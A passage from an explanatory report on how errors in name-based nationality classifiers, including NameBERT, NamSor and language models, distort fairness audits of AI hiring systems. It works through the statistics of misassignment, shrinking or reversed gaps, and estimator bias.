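
F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A country's F1 score is twice the number of its nationals the classifier identifies correctly, divided by the sum of its true nationals and the people the classifier assigns to it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so Bhutan counts as much as China, whereas accuracy gives each person the same weight, so China counts for far more.

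An invented test set of 900 Russians, 80 Ukrainians and 20 Belarusians shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Assigned Russia | Assigned Ukraine | Assigned Belarus | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **900 Russians** | 880 | 20 | 0 | 0.95 |
| **80 Ukrainians** | 50 | 30 | 0 | 0.45 |
| **20 Belarusians** | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier is right for 910 of the 1,000 people (91%), and its macro-F1 is 0.47. It never identifies a Belarusian, but this failure barely lowers its accuracy.

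NameBERT's academic data is also uneven, with a few countries such as China, the United States and France supplying most of the names. Ming and colleagues tested NameBERT on a cleaner set with at most 1,000 names per country. It was right for 70% of names from the better-represented countries and 48% of names from countries with fewer than 6,000 names in the full dataset. Adding names invented by GPT-5 to the training data raised accuracy for the less-represented countries only to 50.5%. When the test set also included invented names, the same addition appeared to raise accuracy for these countries from 28% to 77%. Most of that gain probably comes from learning what GPT-5's invented names look like, since accuracy on real names rose so little.

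The country mix also makes it hard to say whether GPT-5 is better than NameBERT. GPT-5's 58.6% comes from a sample with at most 50 names per country, and NameBERT's 69.9% from one dominated by large countries. GPT-5 has the higher macro-F1, 0.521 against 0.349, which suggests it does better on small countries. But macro-F1 includes precision, which also changes with the mix of people in the test. Running both on the same names would settle the question, but Ming and colleagues report no such comparison.

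### Recall for 22 countries

An auditor can see from macro-F1 that a classifier does badly on some countries, but not which ones. Inoshita's published confusion matrices cover only 15 of the 99 nationalities. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* (Sebo, 2023) gives a much fuller list. Sebo tested NamSor, a commercial name-recognition service, on 88,699 authors of medical papers, taking the country of each author's institution as the true country. To limit the number of foreign researchers in the sample, Sebo chose 22 countries where migrants make up less than 2.5% of the population.

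NamSor also gives a probability with each answer. The last two columns show what happens if an auditor drops every name with a probability below 50%.

| Country | Recall, all names | Names kept at 50% cut-off | Recall among names kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 94.0% | 98% | 95.5% |
| Pakistan | 93.8% | 91% | 97.3% |
| Poland | 91.2% | 90% | 95.2% |
| Japan | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% |
| China | 75.8% | 79% | 80.4% |
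| India | 63.5% | 63% | 75.1% |
| Kenya | 56.0% | 70% | 69.7% |
| Tanzania | 43.5% | 58% | 54.8% |
| Nepal | 30.6% | 49% | 35.6% |
| Iraq | 26.8% | 50% | 33.7% |
| Philippines | 0% | 46% | 0% |

NamSor's recall over the whole sample was 72.7%. The plain average over the 22 countries is lower, at 59%, because Poland supplied a fifth of the names and because Brazil, Mexico and Cuba scored zero. NamSor assigns names only to origins in Asia, Africa and Europe, and it traced most Brazilian, Mexican and Cuban names to Portugal or Spain. Recall rises to 83% for Mexico and 86% for Cuba if "Spain" counts as correct for any Spanish-speaking country in the Americas, and to 58% for Brazil if "Portugal" counts as correct.

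NamSor's accuracy for Nepali names depends on which of its outputs the auditor uses. It assigned Nepal as the *country* for 31% of Nepali researchers, but "Nepalese" as the *ethnicity* for 68%. The software evidently has enough information to recognise most of these names, yet it still assigns many of them to another country. For Iraq, the two outputs were about equally poor.

Discarding uncertain names cuts the overall error rate for countries from 27% to 19%, but it also changes the population being audited, because the cut-off removes 2% of the Vietnamese researchers and half of the Nepali and Iraqi ones. Recall for Nepal hardly improves. Even with a cut-off of 70%, which leaves a fifth of the Nepali names, NamSor gets only 32% of those right, so an auditor still can't say much about Nepalis.

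Some of these errors come from how the names were labelled. NamSor assigned Muhammad Bilal to Pakistan and Abdullah Al Mamun to Bangladesh, and Sebo had to count both as wrong because the men work at Chinese universities. In other cases the software was plainly wrong, as when it assigned Karol Deutsch, a researcher in Poland, to Germany, probably because of the surname. Sebo estimates that foreigners make up less than 5% of the sample. For this estimate, Sebo took the number of confident errors as the maximum number of foreigners, but divided it by the number of all names. Dividing by only the number of names that passed the 70% cut-off gives 7.4%. Either way, foreign researchers can't explain most of the errors in this sample.

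### What happens on names from a new source

Classifiers usually do worse on names from a different source than their training data. Ming and colleagues ran four classifiers on academics' names, Wikipedia names, and names invented by a language model, 100 per country. One of them, EthnicSeer, is an older classifier that was trained on Wikipedia names and sorts people into 12 ethnic groups.

| Classifier | Groups | Academics | Wikipedia | Invented names |
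|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name2Nat | 99 | 46.7% | 95.8% (trained on these) | 23.8% |
| NameBERT | 99 | 69.9% (same source as training) | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| NamePrism | 39 | 58.9% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| EthnicSeer | 12 | 67.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |

Name2Nat's score of 95.8% is weak evidence that it can infer nationality, because the package looks up names that appear in Wikipedia. Its 46.7% on academics is a better guide to how it would do on job applicants, though part of the drop occurs because Name2Nat has no label for Spain, Sweden or Poland.

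NameBERT's score falls 15 points when the test names come from Wikipedia instead of academics, but less than one point when it sorts names into 39 groups. Its ability to identify broad groups carries over to Wikipedia much better than its ability to separate neighbouring countries. The invented names give every country equal weight, which lowers the scores of both 99-country classifiers. These names may be unusually easy for classifiers with broad groups, because a language model asked for a Japanese name will probably invent a very typical one.

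An auditor can expect a similar drop from the accuracy reported in a classifier's own paper, because the names in a company's applicant records come from neither Wikipedia nor academic journals.

### Why language models do better on Wikipedia names

GPT-4.1-mini infers the right nationality for 76% of Wikipedia names, but GPT-5, a stronger model, does so for 59% of academics' names. Both tests had 99 labels and similar numbers of names per country, although the lists of countries differ. The most plausible explanations seem to be that the models recognise famous people or that the labels on the academic data are often wrong.

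Inoshita's second study provides direct evidence that recognition helps. The system was 81.4% accurate when prompted to recall famous namesakes and 75.0% accurate without that step. This difference doesn't measure how much recognition contributed to the 75.0%, because a model can recognise someone without being prompted to. The gain also isn't all from recognising the people in the test, because a famous namesake can help the model classify an unknown person's name.

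AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models*, tested 12 language models on Wikipedia names with 166 nationalities, and GPT-4o did best, at 76%. They found clear cases of memorisation, such as a model giving the exact birth date of Sho Yano, an American with a Japanese name. But they judged memorisation to be limited because the predicted nationality differed from the predicted country of origin for only 0.8% of people. This is a poor measure of whether a model recognises someone, because a model that recognises Angela Merkel answers "Germany" to both questions. The measure mostly picks up famous emigrants. Counting how often the models give a correct birth date would be more informative, but the dataset has no birth dates.

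Tests on people who aren't famous show that language models can infer a lot from a name, though these tests use easier categories. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, ran six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on voters in Florida and North Carolina. Working from names, the models matched self-reported race for up to 84.7% of voters, compared with 68.2% for the standard method based on surnames and addresses. Adding details such as party registration raised the best figure to 86.7%. In India, the models were right about 99.2% of members of parliament from constituencies reserved for particular groups, but only 74.0% of people in land records, whom Dasanaike sorted by caste. The models may have done better on the members of parliament because they recognized them, but the different categories in the two tasks could also explain the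 gap.

The evidence on noisy labels is at least as strong. GPT-4o judged 84% of the academic labels in NameBERT's training data plausible. If the same share holds for GPT-5's test sample, and GPT-5 matched none of the implausible labels, then it matched about 70% of the plausible ones (58.6 divided by 84.1). Bad labels could therefore account for roughly 11 of the 17 points between the two tests. The true contribution could be smaller, since GPT-5 may have matched some implausible labels, or larger, since a plausible label can still be wrong.

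Nationality labels based on a scholar's early affiliation can be wrong. Ghorbanpour, Zordan Malaguth and Akbaritabar (2025), in *Differentiating Emigration from Return Migration of Scholars Using Name-Based Nationality Detection Models*, studied scholars whose affiliation had moved from the United States to China. In the most recent period, 79% of them had Chinese names, but only 41% had begun their academic careers in China. Many were probably Chinese citizens who first published as students in America. Such labels would list them as American, so a language model that correctly answered "China" would be marked wrong.

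Initials probably contribute too, since a classifier can infer little from a first name like "Q." Some of the labels drawn from Wikipedia are also wrong. AlNuaimi and colleagues found that the dataset labels some athletes from Brazil, Panama, Cuba and Venezuela as American, although the models had identified their nationalities correctly. This is possibly because Name2Nat takes its labels from nationality words in Wikipedia's categories, and a category about the Pan American Games contains the word "American".

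Noisy labels therefore probably explain a good part of the difference, and recognition of famous people probably explains some of the rest. Separating the two effects would require testing one model on both famous and unknown people whose citizenship is on record, which none of these studies does. The 59% figure probably understates how accurately GPT-5 can infer nationality from an applicant's name, and the 76% and 82% figures probably overstate how accurately GPT-4.1-mini can. Newer models may do better than either. Ming and colleagues timed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on names but did not report their accuracy.

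### Migrants and their descendants

Few studies report accuracy separately for people whose names come from outside their country of citizenship. AlNuaimi and colleagues come closest, breaking down accuracy by the race that each model assigned. GPT-4o gave the right nationality for 85% of people it classed as Asian and 56% of those it classed as Hispanic, and no other model passed 50% on the Hispanic group. The researchers attribute the errors to confusion between Latin Americans and US citizens with Latin American names, and to the mislabeled athletes. A majority vote of all 12 models was right 72% of the time, less often than GPT-4o alone, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement between two language models is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct.

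GPT-4.1-mini assigned Francis Zé, a Cameroonian, to France and Santokh Singh Matharu, a Kenyan with a Punjabi name, to India. Inoshita lists the second error among the near misses, although the study's own map puts Kenya and India in different regions. The prompts that ask the model to recall famous namesakes corrected Matharu's label to Kenyan. They also changed Mohammed Muftawu's label from Ghanaian to German and Riad Hammadou's from Algerian to French, apparently because the model recalled namesakes with those nationalities.

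A Kenyan warehouse applicant with a name like Matharu's has no Wikipedia page, so the classifier would probably label him Indian. It would label many other Kenyans of Indian descent the same way. That is an error in an audit of citizenship, though perhaps not in one of national origin.

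## How random misassignment shrinks a measured gap

When a classifier labels a Belarusian applicant as Russian, that applicant's outcome counts towards the Russian average. Each assigned group is therefore a mixture of nationalities, and the difference between two mixtures is usually smaller than the difference between the nationalities themselves. If the mistakes are random in a particular sense, an auditor can calculate how much smaller.

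### The mixing formula

Misassignment is random if, among people of the same true nationality, those the classifier gets wrong have the same average outcome as those it gets right. For example, if the classifier labels half of a company's Belarusian applicants as Russian because of their names, that half must reach the shortlist as often as the other half. Epidemiologists call this nondifferential misclassification. Error rates can still differ between nationalities, so the classifier can miss half of the Belarusians and hardly any Russians.

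Let μ_k be the true average outcome for country k. The average outcome of everyone assigned to country j is then

m_j = Σ_k P(true k | assigned j) · μ_k

In words, the measured average for country j is an average of the countries' true averages, weighted by each true nationality's share of the group assigned to j. The weight on country j's own average is the classifier's precision for j. Without the assumption, μ_k in the last term would have to be replaced by the average for the members of country k whom the classifier put in group j, which could be almost anything.

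With two countries, A and B, and precisions π_A and π_B, the formula gives

m_A = π_A·μ_A + (1 − π_A)·μ_B

m_B = (1 − π_B)·μ_A + π_B·μ_B

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

m_A − m_B = (π_A + π_B − 1)·(μ_A − μ_B)

The first bracket is the shrinkage factor, which multiplies the true gap to give the measured one. In the earlier example of 80 Russians and 20 Ukrainians, the precisions were 93.3% and 60%, so the factor is 0.533 and a true gap of 20 points is measured as 10.7.

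*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) traces this result to a 1973 paper by Aigner and writes the factor equivalently as 1 minus the sum of the two groups' shares of outsiders. The factor equals 1 only when both groups are pure, and 0 when the two assigned groups have the same make-up. It turns negative only if the two recalls add up to less than 100%, which would make the classifier worse than guessing. So with two countries, random errors can hide most of a gap, but they can't create one where none exists, and they won't reverse one if the classifier is better than guessing.

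A better classifier doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Chasalow and colleagues showed that even with an ideal classifier, which gives the exact probability of each group for every name and address, assigning everyone to their most probable group still shrinks the gap by the same formula. If most people named Y. Wang are Chinese, even the ideal classifier has to label all of them Chinese. Statisticians call a gap computed this way, with one assigned nationality per person, a thresholded estimator.

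### Nine hundred Russians and a hundred Belarusians

Suppose a company has 900 Russian and 100 Belarusian applicants, and a classifier with a recall of 95% for Russians and 50% for Belarusians:

| | Assigned Russia | Assigned Belarus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly Russian** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| **Truly Belarusian** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Total** | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

Precision is 94.5% (855/905) for Russia and 52.6% (50/95) for Belarus, so the shrinkage factor is 0.945 + 0.526 − 1 = 0.47. If the company's language model shortlists 40% of Russians and 30% of Belarusians, the auditor reports a gap of 4.7 percentage points instead of 10.

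Nearly all of the error is in the Belarusian rate. The measured Russian rate is 39.4%, close to the true rate, while the measured Belarusian rate is 34.7%, because almost half of the people labeled Belarusian are Russian. If an auditor ranked dozens of countries this way, the measured rates for small countries would tend to cluster around the rate of whichever large country has similar names.

The classifier's overall accuracy of 90.5% doesn't reveal this, and labeling everyone Russian would score 90%. Contamination of the Belarusian group depends on the number of misassigned Russians rather than the percentage, and 5% of a large group can be as many people as half of a small one.

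The factor also depends on how many people of each nationality apply. The next table keeps the two recalls fixed and changes only the Belarusian share of the applicants:

| Belarusian share | Accuracy | Precision, Russia | Precision, Belarus | Factor | 10-point gap reported as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.1% | 98.9% | 16.9% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 52.6% | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 81.5% | 81.6% | 81.1% | 0.63 | 6.3 |
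| 50% | 72.5% | 65.5% | 90.9% | 0.56 | 5.6 |

Accuracy is highest in the first row, where the audit misses five sixths of the gap. With equal numbers of each nationality, accuracy drops to 72.5% but the factor improves to 0.56. That is slightly below the factor at 30%, because the many missed Belarusians now dilute the Russian group.

Audits are hard to compare when their applicant pools have different mixes of countries. Two companies with the same bias, audited with the same classifier, would have measured gaps of 1.6 and 6.3 points if Belarusians made up 2% of one applicant pool and 30% of the other. If the Belarusian share of one company's applicants rose over several years, its measured gap would widen even if it treated everyone the same way as before. Precision figures from the classifier's test set don't help unless the test set has the same mix of countries as the applicants.

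Farahat's data show the same effect in a different setting. A language model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat sorted them into ten groups by how likely the model was to call similar jobs remote. Where remote work was rarest, the model wrongly flagged only 10 of 3,502 on-site postings (0.3%), but those 10 were 38% of everything it flagged. Where remote work was most common, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of on-site postings, and they were only 7% of the flagged group. (These figures take the employer's own "remote" field as the truth. That field was itself unreliable: 86% of the apparently wrong flags were on postings whose text described remote jobs.)

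### The cost in sample size

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of people needed to detect a gap is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so shrinking the gap to 0.47 of its true value multiplies the required sample by 1/0.47², or about 4.5.

The full increase in the required sample size is a little larger in the Russian and Belarusian example, because the assigned Belarusian group is also smaller than the true one and its outcomes vary slightly more. The table gives the number of applicants an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The last two rows give the number needed if the classifier improves for only one country.

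| Recall, Russia | Recall, Belarus | Reported gap | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10.0 points | 1,860 |
| 95% | 50% | 4.7 points | 9,370 |
| 99% | 50% | 7.9 points | 4,870 |
| 95% | 100% | 6.9 points | 2,980 |

Cutting the Russian error rate from 5% to 1% improves the estimate of the gap's size more than finding every Belarusian would. If an auditor only wants to know whether a gap exists, finding every Belarusian helps more, because it doubles the number of Belarusians in the group.

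Farahat points out that labeling ten times as many records cuts the standard error by about two thirds but does not change the bias. With 100,000 applicants, the auditor's 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.7 to 5.7 points, which is narrow but far below the true gap of 10.

Random errors shrink the measured gap in a single two-group comparison on average, but it doesn't follow that a statistically significant result is especially trustworthy. *On the Impact of Misclassification in an Ordinal Exposure Variable* (Wang and Gustafson, 2014) describes the common habit of reporting uncorrected results and calling them conservative, on the grounds that any correction would only make the effect larger.

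Burstyn, Yang and Schnatter (2014), in *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies*, explain why. Random misclassification makes real effects harder to detect, but it leaves the rate of false alarms unchanged when there is no effect. A larger share of the significant findings is then false. Their formula for that share is

α·π₀ / (α·π₀ + power·(1 − π₀))

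where α is the significance level, π₀ is the probability that there is no real effect, and power is the chance of detecting one that exists.

Suppose an auditor tests 100 separate pairs of countries and 10 of them have real gaps. With perfect records and 80% power, the auditor expects 8 true findings and 4.5 false ones, so 36% of the findings are false. With the classifier from the example and the same 1,860 applicants per comparison, power falls to about 24%. The auditor then expects only 2.4 true findings but still 4.5 false ones, so 65% are false. An auditor who uses a poor classifier to screen a long list of nationalities for any significant gap may therefore publish mostly false findings.

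Misclassification mattered much less in one of Burstyn and colleagues' own simulations of medical studies. It raised the typical share of false findings only from 21% to 25% when the effect being studied was large enough to be detected 80% of the time despite the errors. The harm is greatest for weak effects and small samples, which are usual for small nationalities.

### Many countries at once

Real audits cover more than two countries. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, express the mixing formula as a matrix calculation for any number of groups. They studied race inferred from names and addresses, but the algebra applies equally to nationality. In the notation used above, the expected measured averages are

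m ≈ diag(Cn)⁻¹ · C(n ∘ μ)

Here n lists the true number of people in each group, and μ lists their true average outcomes. C is the confusion matrix, where C_jk is the probability that a member of group k gets label j. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so n ∘ μ is the number of shortlisted people in each true group.

For the Russians and Belarusians, n ∘ μ is 360 and 30. Multiplying by C moves the shortlisted people to their assigned groups:

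- Russia: 0.95 × 360 + 0.50 × 30 = 357
- Belarus: 0.05 × 360 + 0.50 × 30 = 33

Multiplying n by C moves everyone in the same way and gives totals of 905 and 95. The last step, multiplying by diag(Cn)⁻¹, divides 357 by 905 and 33 by 95, which gives 39.4% and 34.7%, as before. The formula is approximate because the number of people who get each label varies by chance, and the approximation improves as the groups grow.

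Xin and colleagues then ask when misassignment is guaranteed to shrink the differences between groups. They give two conditions. The first, neutrality, is that each assigned group is expected to be as large as the true group:

Cn = n

The second, detailed balance, is that the classifier moves as many people from j to k as from k to j:

C_jk · n_k = C_kj · n_j

(The second condition implies the first, since a group that swaps equal numbers with every other group keeps its size.) Under these conditions, they prove that the spread of the group averages, measured as their squared distances from the overall average weighted by group size, can't increase. The proof rescales C into a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying by such a matrix can shorten the vector of deviations from the overall average but can't lengthen it.

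Few classifiers will meet detailed balance exactly. In the voter records that Xin and colleagues use, the proxy labeled 140,072 Black voters as white and 82,036 white voters as Black, and they call these errors comparatively balanced. Errors between countries can be more lopsided, as when classifiers label Belarusians as Russian.

The guarantee holds even if the classifier meets neither of the 2026 paper's conditions. Wang and Gustafson had already proved that random misclassification never increases the power of a general test for differences between groups, whatever the confusion matrix, as long as outcomes vary equally within each group. A step in their proof also shows that misclassification can't widen the spread of the averages, because each measured average is an average of true averages, and averaging can't spread numbers further apart.

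That protection is weaker than it sounds. It covers the spread across all the groups together, not the gap between any particular two.

### How a third country can reverse a gap

Suppose an auditor compares Polish, Mexican and Peruvian applicants. The classifier never confuses Poles with either of the other groups, but it labels 10% of Mexicans as Peruvian and 40% of Peruvians as Mexican.

| | Applicants | True shortlist rate | Assigned to country | Measured shortlist rate |
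|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland** | 800 | 40% | 800 | 40% |
| **Mexico** | 200 | 45% | 340 | 33.2% |
| **Peru** | 400 | 20% | 260 | 21.9% |

The model shortlists Mexicans at a rate 5 points higher than Poles, but the audit measures a gap of 6.8 points in favour of Poles. The gap is reversed because 160 of the 340 people assigned to Mexico are Peruvians, and only 32 of those Peruvians were shortlisted.

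None of the usual warning signs is present. The classifier is right for 87% of all applicants, for 90% of Mexicans and for every Pole. As the theorems imply, random misassignment shrank the overall spread, cutting it roughly in half. The gap between Mexicans and Peruvians fell from 25 points to 11.3, and the one between Poles and Peruvians fell slightly, but the comparison between Mexicans and Poles went wrong.

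The gap between Mexico and Poland reversed because Poland's true rate lies between Mexico's and Peru's. Each Peruvian misclassified as Mexican pulls the Mexican group's average from 45% towards 20%, and the average falls below Poland's 40% once Peruvians make up more than a fifth of the group. In this example they make up 47%. In epidemiology, Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990) showed in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect* that, with more than two categories, purely random errors can exaggerate or reverse the estimate for a category at an intermediate level of risk.

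With a small change to the example, misassignment would exaggerate the gap. If the model shortlisted 38% of Mexicans, a slightly lower share than for Poles, the true gap of 2 points would appear as 10.5 points. An auditor who assumed that random errors always shrink gaps would wrongly consider that estimate conservative.

The medical paper *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* describes what happens when a classifier confuses only two of three groups. The measured gap between those two groups always shrinks, unless a label is more likely to be wrong than right. The measured gap between either of them and the third group can shrink or grow. If the classifier in a name audit confuses Mexicans with Peruvians but neither with Poles, comparing Mexicans with Peruvians is therefore safer than comparing Mexicans with Poles, but only in that the direction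 of the error is more predictable.

Random misassignment is not guaranteed to shrink a measured trend, even when the countries are ordered. An auditor might rank countries by income and test whether applicants from richer ones do better. Dosemeci and colleagues give examples in which random errors reverse the slope of such a trend. Wang and Gustafson found cases in which errors make a trend *easier* to detect. In one, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the trend in correct data had a 92.7% chance in misclassified data. They had to search thousands of simulated scenarios to find these cases, and they advise against counting on the effect.

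Comparing Mexicans with everyone else leaves only two groups, but it does not solve the problem. The true gap is 11.7 points in the Mexicans' favour, since the model shortlisted 400 of the other 1,200 applicants. Precision is 52.9% for "Mexican" and 98.1% for "everyone else", which gives a shrinkage factor of 0.51. The measured gap should therefore be about 6 points, but it is actually −2.3 points.

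The formula fails for the merged groups because it assumes that the people wrongly labeled Mexican are a random selection from everyone else. Here, they are all Peruvians, whose shortlist rate is half that of the Poles. Errors that are random within each country stop being random when an auditor merges countries with different outcomes.

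## When misassignment depends on the outcome

The shrinkage factor holds only if the classifier's mistakes are random within each nationality, and names give auditors several reasons to doubt that they are. Suppose a classifier correctly labels Belarusians who use Belarusian spellings, such as Aliaksandr, but labels those who use Russian spellings as Russian. If a language model also shortlists the two groups at different rates, the classifier's errors are related to the outcome even among Belarusians, which makes this a case of outcome-dependent misassignment.

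Take the company with 900 Russian and 100 Belarusian applicants again, where the classifier finds half of the Belarusians. The overall shortlist rates stay at 40% and 30%, and only the split among the Belarusians varies:

| Shortlist rate, Belarusians labeled correctly | Shortlist rate, Belarusians labeled Russian | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 4.7 points |
| 20% | 40% | 10.5 points |
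| 10% | 50% | 16.3 points |
| 40% | 20% | −1.1 points |

The true gap is 10 points and the confusion matrix is the same in every row. In the second row, two errors nearly cancel, so the auditor gets the right answer by luck. In the last row, the auditor reports a slight bias in favour of Belarusians.

### Why names and outcomes go together within one nationality

Marriage is the best-measured link. Most married women in the United States take their husband's surname, so a classifier that relies on it infers his origins instead of hers. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used voter files from six southern states, which record self-reported race, to test the standard American method for inferring race from names and addresses. In North Carolina, older voter files also show a woman's surname before she changed it. Among Asian women who shared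 the surname of a partner of another race, the method was right for 13.5% using the current surname and 40.1% using the earlier one. For Hispanic women, the figures were 10.9% and 50.6%.

These women also differ politically from others of their race. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35.4% of those with a White partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. Those with a White partner were also more likely to vote in 2024 (85.1% versus 75.1%). Dasanaike couldn't tell whether the partners had influenced the women's politics or the women had already differed before meeting them, but the problem for someone estimating a gap is the same in both cases.

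Names can also correlate with income, for reasons that may include marriage. Dasanaike's October 2026 study of language models as classifiers found that Hispanic voters with White-sounding names tend to live in wealthier neighbourhoods. Some of their families may have changed their names or chosen local ones generations ago. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) says immigrant families balance their identity against the risk of name-based stigma when they name their children. If the families that choose local names also tend to be better educated, a classifier will more often miss the immigrants' grandchildren who do well.

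Surnames also carry some information about class, and economists use them to follow social status across generations. *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (2026) reviews this method and reports that the estimates are sensitive to how researchers draw their samples.

The evidence on religion is more direct. Dasanaike asked Gemini 3 Flash to infer the religious sect of Lebanese voters. The model correctly identified 97.2% of the Armenian Orthodox but only 34.2% of the Greek Catholics. A nationality classifier may well label Lebanese citizens with Armenian names as Armenian. If the audited system treats that minority differently from other Lebanese, the classifier's errors will be correlated with the outcome.

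Colonial naming can hide people in the same way. Gemini classified only 0.2% of a sample of Costa Rican voters as Indigenous, compared with 2.4% in the census, and Dasanaike attributes such failures to Indigenous people having Spanish names. Many Filipinos also have Spanish surnames, which may be why NamSor recognised none of them in Sebo's test. These figures show that classifiers miss such people, but not whether Filipinos with Spanish surnames have different outcomes from other Filipinos.

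Pipal and colleagues compared North Carolina voters of the same race and county and detected no association between how typically Black a voter's surname was and the voter's party or age, though they call this a limited test. When there is no such association, the shrinkage result of Chasalow and colleagues holds within each area. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) allows for a possible association by sorting surnames into nine groups that roughly follow country of origin and testing how much its results depend on differences between the groups.

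### The thresholded estimator

Chen and colleagues worked out what happens to a measured gap when the errors are not random. Their thresholded estimator assigns a person to group u only if the classifier's probability for u is above a cut-off q, which must be at least 50%. It drops anyone who doesn't reach the cut-off for either group. The measured average for group u is

μ̂_q(u) = Σ_i 1(Â_i = u)·Y_i / Σ_i 1(Â_i = u)

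Y_i is person i's outcome and Â_i is their assigned group. The term 1(Â_i = u) equals 1 if person i is assigned to group u and 0 otherwise, so the formula is the average outcome of everyone assigned to u.

In a large sample, the error in each group's average approaches

μ̂_q(u) − μ(u) → Δ₁C₁ − Δ₂C₂ + (Δ₁ − Δ₂)C₃

The two Δ terms are differences in outcome:

- Δ₁ compares people within the assigned group. It is the average outcome of the outsiders whom the classifier wrongly put in u, minus that of the true members it put there.
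- Δ₂ compares people within the true group. It is the average outcome of the members of u whom the classifier missed or dropped, minus that of the members it found.

The C terms depend only on the classifier's error rates. C₁ is recall × (1 − precision), C₂ is precision × (1 − recall), and C₃ is (1 − recall) × (1 − precision). Collecting the terms gives a simpler version of the same formula:

error = (1 − precision)·Δ₁ − (1 − recall)·Δ₂

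The first part is the effect of including outsiders, and the second is the effect of excluding members. When misassignment is random, the missing members resemble those who remain, so Δ₂ is zero and only the effect of the outsiders is left. The shrinkage factor applies in this case.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the other case with an imaginary lender that approves everyone with a high income and rejects everyone else, whatever their race:

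| Neighbourhood | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| **High income** | 70 applicants, all approved | 30 applicants, all approved |
| **Low income** | 30 applicants, all rejected | 70 applicants, all rejected |

The lender approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b, so the true gap is 40 points. An auditor who knows only where applicants live assigns everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to a and everyone in the low-income one to b. The lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and rejects everyone in the low-income one, so the auditor reports a gap of 100 points.

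Here Δ₁ is zero because neighbours always get the same decision, so all the error comes from Δ₂. The lender approved every member of group a whom the auditor found and rejected every member the auditor missed, so Δ₂ for a is −100 points. Recall is 70%, so the auditor missed 30% of a, and the measured approval rate for a is 0.3 × 100 = 30 points too high. By the same reasoning, the measured rate for b is 30 points too low.

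### The weighted estimator

The weighted estimator doesn't force anyone into a single group. It counts each person in every group, in proportion to the probability of belonging to it:

μ̂_W(u) = Σ_i P(A_i = u | Z_i)·Y_i / Σ_i P(A_i = u | Z_i)

A_i is the person's true group and Z_i is whatever the classifier uses, such as a name. If the probability that Y. Wang is Chinese is 55%, that applicant counts as 0.55 of a person in the Chinese average. Provided the probabilities are correct for the people in the audit, the error approaches

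μ̂_W(u) − μ(u) → −E[Cov(1(A = u), Y | Z)] / P(A = u)

The covariance, Cov, compares people for whom the classifier has identical information, which in a name audit means people with the same name. It is positive if members of u do better than their namesakes from other groups, and negative if they do worse. E averages it over all names, and P(A = u) is the group's share of applicants. The minus sign means that weighting understates the average outcome of a group whose members do better than their namesakes, because it credits some of their success to other groups. Dividing by the group's share means that the same covariance causes a larger error for a smaller group.

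In the lending example, neighbours always get the same decision, so the covariance is zero and weighting recovers the true gap of 40 points. (A similar result can hold when the audited model itself decides from the name.)

In Chen and colleagues' second example, approval rates differ between groups within each neighbourhood. The lender approves 80% of group b and 70% of group a in the high-income neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in the low-income one. Group a's overall approval rate is still 10 points higher, because more of its members live in the high-income neighbourhood. Thresholding estimates this gap at 46 points and weighting at 18.4. The weighted estimate is still too high because members of b do better than their neighbours from a. When the group that does better overall also does better than its neighbours, weighting understates the gap.

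### Seventeen million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues found that second pattern in about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The applicants had reported their race, so the researchers could compare the proxy's estimate with the true gap. The public records leave out names, so the proxy was the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small statistical area.

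Thresholding estimated the White approval rate accurately but put the Black and Hispanic rates too low, so it overstated both groups' gaps with White applicants. Black applicants in heavily Black tracts had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere, and thresholding counts mainly the first group as Black. The same was true of Hispanic applicants.

Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. An auditor who discards uncertain names takes the same risk, because the people who remain have the most typical names for their country and may also have unusually good or bad outcomes. Chen and colleagues don't recommend the 50% cut-off either. It did better only because two opposing errors partly cancelled, which might not happen with other data.

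Weighting understated the gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

An auditor who computes both estimates can't safely assume that the true gap lies between them, even though it did here. Both estimates were too high in the second lending example and too low in Pipal and colleagues' sample of North Carolina voters. White voters in that sample were 52.9 percentage points less likely than Black voters to be registered Democrats. Thresholding understated that gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the classifier, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%.

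### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues separated the effect of mixing groups from the effect of outcome-dependent errors. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average monthly car insurance premiums for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They calculated how much more each minority group would pay than White voters using self-reported race, and again using race inferred from names and ZIP codes.

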